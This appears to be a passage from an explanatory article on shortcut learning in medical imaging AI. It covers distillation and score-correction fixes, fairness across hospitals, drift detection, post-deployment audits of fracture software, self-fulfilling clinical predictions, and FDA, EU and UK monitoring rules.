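The student matched or slightly outperformed a network trained on data without the cue, including on external skin images. It also outperformed Group DRO and Just Train Twice when the training data contained two planted cues. The student needed guidance at the middle layers, because its AUROC on X-rays with noise fell from 0.69 to 0.61 when it imitated only the teacher's final output.

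But distillation did not remove every shortcut. With the noise cue, the difference in sensitivity was still 38 percentage points, compared with 100 after ordinary training and 13 for the network trained without the cue. In the brain scans, where the cue was a subtle change of shape, distillation reduced but did not eliminate the difference.

The comparison favours distillation, because its teacher had nearly 600 clean X-rays and the other methods had none. Boland and colleagues knew those images were clean because they had planted the cue themselves. A hospital that wanted a clean set of pneumothorax images would have to find and exclude those showing chest drains, and it might still miss a difference in exposure. A developer with such a set could also simply use the teacher, so distillation is worthwhile only if the student outperforms it.

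### Correcting the scores after training

Kina and Petersen treat a shortcut as a calibration problem, which is why their correction for chest drains rescales each group's scores to a common prevalence. For a score r from a group with prevalence π_g, the score at a chosen prevalence π* is:

corrected score = (π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g))(1 − r)]

Suppose that 75% of training patients with a drain had a pneumothorax and 25% of those without a drain did. A model gives a new patient with a drain a score of 70% and another without a drain a score of 50%. Adjusting both scores to a common prevalence of 50% removes the effect of the difference in prevalence between the groups. The scores become 44% and 75%, so the patient without a drain now ranks higher.

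The formula assumes that the original scores are well calibrated. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate calibration curve for each group on validation images weighted so that pneumothorax was equally common in both.

The comparison used the harmonic mean of two AUROCs, one for patients whose drain status agreed with the label and one for patients whose drain status did not. This average is low if either AUROC is low. For the DenseNet-121, the correction raised the average from 0.37 to 0.73. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set, reached 0.56. The correction also did best on a second dataset, ahead of a method that needs someone to mark the location of the disease.

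Kina and Petersen also tried a training penalty that narrows the gap in average score between patients with and without a drain, applied separately to patients with and without pneumothorax. For the foundation model MedImageInsight, the penalty gave the best result, 0.83, compared with about 0.80 for the correction, but the difference is too small to favour either method.

Both approaches can work with a frozen encoder, unlike adversarial training and disentanglement, which have to change the encoder's features. However, the correction after training requires knowing whether each new patient has the cue. This is easy when the cue is the hospital but harder when it is a drain, which a person or another model must first detect.

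The same formula can restore a real difference in prevalence. In the two-hospital example, the reweighted model assumes a prevalence of 16% and gives a patient with the sign a score of 43%. Adjusting that score for each hospital's own prevalence gives the correct figures of 63% at A and 8% at B.

### Whether a fair model stays fair elsewhere

A method can equalise error rates across patient groups at the hospital that supplied the training data but not at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the published version of their earlier preprint. They measured how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups in Boston, and compared those gaps with the gaps in data from other hospitals.

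Overall accuracy carried over well, but fairness often did not. For effusion and age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98 across models. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

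A gap in error rates between women and men can appear when a model moves to a new setting. Yang and colleagues trained a model on Stanford's data, where it wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

The researchers then looked for a better way to choose a model when only data from the training hospital are available. They compared eight rules for selecting among models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, finding and attribute. On average, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the training hospital's data. Among the training methods, adversarial removal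 had the smallest average gap.

Yang and colleagues' p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison of selection rules greatly overstates the certainty. The test they name could not produce such a small value from 42 results per rule, so they presumably applied it to their 1,000 random resamples of those results. The rule is also a guide only to average results, because Brown and colleagues' effusion experiment showed that encoding is a poor measure of harm in any one model.

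Most training methods have not been tested even on independent external data. Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 322 published comparative studies of foundation models, of which 97 included a version of the model validated on such data. The studies gave no consistent ranking of methods that change the data, the objective or the internal features.

### When the removed information matters

The main objection to removing a cue is that this can also remove medical information. In the two-hospital example, a perfect detector would flag 30% of patients at A and 2% at B, so its output would reveal something about the hospital. A model whose output revealed nothing about the hospital would have to flag the same share of patients at both. With 100 patients from each hospital, it would be wrong for at least 28 of the 200, whatever that share was.

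The usual reply is to require independence separately among sick patients and healthy ones, a condition called separation. A perfect detector meets it because it flags every sick patient and no healthy one at both hospitals. But real detectors are imperfect, so separation, like equal error rates, may require a model to do worse for one group to match its results in another.

Removing an attribute can also make real signs harder to interpret. Women's hearts are smaller than men's on average, so the same heart width on an X-ray can be normal for a man but indicate enlargement in a woman. A network that had discarded everything related to sex might be unable to tell the difference. Boland and colleagues similarly criticize disentanglement for assuming that the separated feature is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

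Some researchers now aim for a model that would give the same patient the same answer if only the attribute changed. In theory, this property would hold in every hospital, whatever the mix of patients. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that this approach can also imply separation, with the same drawbacks, and that the approach's validity depends on deciding exactly what would change with the attribute. For a patient's sex, that could include breast tissue, body and heart size, and the risk of disease itself.

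The objection is weak when the feature being removed is pen ink or a hospital's marker, because a tester can change either without changing the disease. It is much stronger for age and sex. Kina and Petersen argue that their correction avoids this loss because it adjusts only the scores and leaves the model's internal features unchanged. If a hospital later finds that the difference in prevalence is real, it can reverse the correction, whereas recovering a feature removed during training would require retraining the model.

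## Monitoring after approval and the rules that require it

Even a well-trained model can fail after a hospital installs it, because scanners, patients and staff habits change. The hospital can monitor the model's input images, its output scores, and the patients' eventual diagnoses.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as images, ages and scanner types | At once | A new scanner or a different mix of patients | A fault present since the first day |
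| Outputs, such as scores and number of alerts | At once | A sudden jump in scores | More missed cases of a rare disease |
| Diagnoses of flagged patients | Within days | More false alarms | Missed disease |
| Diagnoses of unflagged patients | Days to months | Missed disease | Cases that staff also overlooked |

Output monitoring would have worked for Mia, the breast-screening program, because the number of recalls rose sharply after each mammography machine was updated. But a shortcut learned in training produces no such jump if the hospital's patients and equipment stay the same. To find it, the hospital has to compare the model's performance with what the manufacturer promised, rather than with the previous month's performance.

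### A test of drift detection on real X-rays

Data drift is a distribution shift that develops over time at one site. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) looked for it in 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The images dated from 2016 to 2020, so they included the first wave of COVID-19. The researchers asked whether they could detect drift better by monitoring the performance of a network that identified 14 findings on chest X-rays or by monitoring its inputs.

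The most sensitive of their methods generally combined two descriptions of each X-ray. One was a list of 512 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The other was the detector's 14 scores. Neither needs a diagnosis. The researchers then compared a sample of older images with a sample of newer ones using the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

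If the two samples come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, a computer shuffles the images between the samples many times and recalculates the result each time.

The detector's average AUROC stayed fairly stable through the first wave of COVID-19. The combined test signalled a change when the wave arrived and again when it ended, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. The AUROC may still have worked as a safety check, because the detector may have continued to recognise its 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19. The labels also came from software that read radiologists' reports, and drift can affect such software too.

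A change in the data can be easy to detect without affecting the diagnosis or harming anyone, so a drift alarm is a reason to test the model again. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, draws this distinction in its title.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by adding patients of one kind to the newer sample. The combined test detected added patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up 5% of the sample, but detected those over 65 only at 30%. The method may therefore protect some groups of patients better than others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

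Sample size mattered as much. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected extra men once they made up 40% of the newer sample, but with 500 it did not detect them at any level up to 50%. A hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a month would need four months to collect a sample of 4,000.

### Why the number of alerts hides missed fractures

Many hospitals could count alerts more easily than analyse images. Suppose a hospital runs fracture software on 1,000 scans a month, 40 of which show a fracture. The software has a specificity of 94%, and its sensitivity drops from 90% to 55%.

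| Each month | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures flagged | 36 | 22 |
| Fractures missed | 4 | 18 |
| False alarms | 58 | 58 |
| All alerts | 94 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 38% | 28% |

The software now misses more than four times as many fractures but raises only 14 fewer alerts a month. The monthly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(1,000 × 0.094 × 0.906), or 9.2, so the fall is about 1.5 standard deviations. If the hospital investigates whenever the count is at least two standard deviations below normal, it has roughly a one-in-three chance of noticing the problem in any given month.

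The fall is clearer over four months, at three standard deviations, but by then the software has missed 72 fractures instead of 16.

The count is also ambiguous. It would fall by the same amount if the software worked as well as before but only 23 patients a month had fractures. If specificity dropped to 92.5% while sensitivity fell, the count would not change, because 14 extra false alarms would replace the 14 lost detections.

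### Auditing scans without an alert

The missed fractures are all among the unflagged scans, so the hospital could ask a radiologist to reread 200 randomly chosen unflagged scans each month without seeing the first report. On average, the radiologist would find about one missed fracture a month before the drop in sensitivity and four after it. If the hospital investigated whenever the radiologist found three or more, it would detect the drop in about 75% of the months after it and raise a false warning in about 6% of the months before it. If the hospital monitored the alert count instead, with a threshold that gave the same rate of false warnings, it would detect the drop in about half of the months after it.

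The audit can also be used to estimate sensitivity. It found four missed fractures in 200 unflagged scans, which implies about 18 in all 920. The software flagged 22 fractures, so its estimated sensitivity is 22 out of about 40, or 55%. One month of data gives only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 32% to 81%. Over a year, the audit would find nearly 50 missed fractures, enough to check whether most were old breaks or came from patients without a cast.

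At five minutes a scan, the audit takes a radiologist about 17 hours a month, while rereading every unflagged scan would take 77 hours. When software only sorts the queue, a radiologist still reads every scan, so the existing reports can be searched for fractures that had no alert. This would take much less time and find most of the 18 fractures, but none that the radiologist also overlooked.

The audit sample has to change when the mix of patients changes. In an example from Kore and colleagues, a hospital always audits 90 men and 10 women because that was once its mix of patients. The software gives more false alarms for women. If the mix reverses, the audit still shows a false-alarm rate just under 10%, although the true rate has risen to 23%.

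### When predictions change the outcomes

Using a model can change the data needed to check whether it works. In the fracture example, suppose that radiologists find 16 of the 18 fractures that the software missed. Measured against their reports, the software's sensitivity would be 22/38, or 58%. If they start to trust the software and find only nine of the 18, its measured sensitivity rises to 22/31, or 71%, because their reports now omit more of the fractures it missed.

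Models that predict future events have a further problem, because staff act on the prediction before the outcome occurs. If treatment prevents the predicted event, the warning looks like a false alarm. If doctors withhold treatment because the model predicts a poor outcome, the prediction can cause that outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this second way and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after it is introduced.

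The table gives an invented example of each. Model A predicts a complication, and prompt treatment halves the risk for the patients it flags. Model B predicts death from cancer, and doctors stop an effective treatment for the patients it rates as high-risk.

| | A, before use | A, in use | B, before use | B, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications or deaths, high-risk patients | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
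| Complications or deaths, low-risk patients | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A hospital that monitored only AUROC would withdraw Model A, whose AUROC falls even though it prevents 20 complications, and keep Model B, whose AUROC rises even though it causes 30 deaths.

Calibration is a better clue in this example. Model B predicted that 50% of its high-risk patients would die, and 80% did. But a hospital that mistook this for ordinary drift might retrain the model on the new records. The retrained model would then predict 80% and seem to justify withholding treatment. Retraining model A would make it rate its high-risk patients as fairly safe, much as the pneumonia models of the 1990s associated asthma with a lower risk of death.

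Stable calibration also does not prove that a model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed the outcomes it predicts. If 40% of patients with a score of 40% had the complication before staff saw the scores, and 40% still do, then acting on the scores has not helped these patients on average.

To find out whether a model helps, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without it. It can first run the model with its alerts hidden from staff, as Mass General Brigham did with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. It can also introduce the alerts on randomly chosen wards and compare deaths or complications with those on the other wards. This is a stronger test, but it needs more patients and more organisation.

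### What US rules require

FDA's device-reporting regulation requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days but do not have to report malfunctions.

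These rules would probably not have exposed the software's failures in the fracture example. Staff have little reason to report a miss that the radiologist corrects. If the radiologist also misses the fracture, the patient may return weeks later, and staff would have to realize that the software had failed to flag it.

FDA also lets companies update their software under a predetermined change control plan, without a new application for each change. The company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry, and FDA reviews the plan with the device. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA issued guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025.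 Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the guidance covers all three routes to market and sets out which changes still need a new submission.

A plan can speed up a repair once someone has found the fault, but it would reveal a shortcut only if the agreed tests were designed to detect one. Software that relies on plaster casts could pass every retraining check in its plan if casts always appeared in the test images at the usual rate. A plan that required separate results for patients without a cast would be much more useful.

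FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. The draft recommends reporting performance by subgroup and discusses plans for monitoring devices in use. For fiscal 2026, FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. FDA moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Companies will not have to follow the guidance's recommendations even once it is final.

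### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to test before sale because its possible inputs and outputs are almost unlimited. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, with comments due by 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposed change of policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely differing advice.

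The paper's most important question is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists three kinds of monitoring under consideration, which would differ greatly in their ability to reveal a shortcut:

- Repeating a benchmark test at intervals would show whether an update had made the model worse. It would not reveal a shortcut that also works on the benchmark.
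- Having clinicians review a sample of cases could reveal one, provided that the sample includes cases without an alert and the clinicians judge them before they see the model's answer.
- Monitoring for a decline in performance would miss any fault that was there from the start.

The trade is reasonable only if companies carry out the monitoring and act on the results. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says the law may already allow FDA to authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain, but in the writers' experience the agency has been reluctant to do so.

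FDA also asks how companies should deal with updates to foundation models they buy from others. Such an update could change which cues a medical product relies on even if the product's maker changed nothing. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible safeguards. FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency, but the device maker would still have to show that the finished device is safe and effective.

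### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires more of manufacturers after sale than the FDA does. A manufacturer must have a plan for collecting data on its device in use, and it must keep gathering clinical evidence or justify not doing so. It must report serious incidents within 15 days at most. It must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk.

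This last duty comes closest to covering the fracture example, in which misses rise from 4 to 18 a month, but the manufacturer would learn of the rise only if hospitals counted and reported the misses. Continuing clinical studies could also reveal a biased function, although the manufacturer decides which patients to study and which subgroups to compare. A study of photographs from ordinary clinics would probably have shown that Moleanalyzer-Pro raised many false alarms. Someone would still have had to separate the marked lesions from the unmarked ones to learn that ink was responsible.

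The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including most AI devices that a notified body must examine. Developers will have to check their training data for biases that could affect health and safety. If a system continues to learn in use, they will have to limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next. Hospitals will also have to monitor the systems they use. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

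Of these requirements, checking the training data is the most likely to expose a shortcut before sale. A developer who compared photographs of melanomas and harmless moles could notice that ink was more common in one group. Whether developers look for such differences depends on how broadly notified bodies interpret the word "bias", which many people associate only with race, sex and age.

Great Britain introduced its own post-market rules in June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Under the British rules, which resemble the EU's, manufacturers must actively collect and analyse data on safety and performance, and report serious incidents within 15 days at most. The rules apply to devices in use, so they would not have covered the Scottish test of Mia, which used past mammograms.

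### Testing the software before buying it

The Scottish study is a good argument for local validation, in which a hospital tests software on its own patients before relying on it. The FDA's device rules do not require hospitals to do this. The usual method is to run the software on past scans and compare its results with diagnoses made without it. A few hundred mammograms would have made Mia's recall rate of 47.7% obvious.

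Small hospitals object that they lack the staff, money and patients. A precise test does need many cases. With 100 fractures, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a 95% interval of about 82% to 95%. If 4% of scans show a fracture, a hospital needs 2,500 scans to find 100, which takes about two years at 100 scans a month. Using past scans avoids the wait, but someone still has to find them and check the diagnoses.

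A much smaller test can still detect a serious failure. Suppose the manufacturer claims a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital tests the software on 20 scans with fractures and rejects it if it misses six or more. The hospital will reject the software about 94% of the time if its true sensitivity is 55%, and about 1% of the time if the claim is correct. A radiologist could check these scans and a similar number of normal ones in an afternoon, at five minutes each.

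If the software's true sensitivity is 80%, the small test will reject it only about one time in five. The test also cannot compare subgroups. It can repeat the weakness of the manufacturer's own test if the hospital picks follow-up scans that show casts or chest drains, so the hospital should use each patient's first scan, taken before treatment.

To answer finer questions, small hospitals could pool their cases and share the cost of reading them, or make the manufacturer pay for the test as a condition of sale. Five hospitals with 20 fractures each would have 100 in total. They would need to check each hospital's results as well as the combined result, because software that found 19 of 20 fractures at four hospitals but only 10 of 20 at the fifth would still have an overall sensitivity of 86%.
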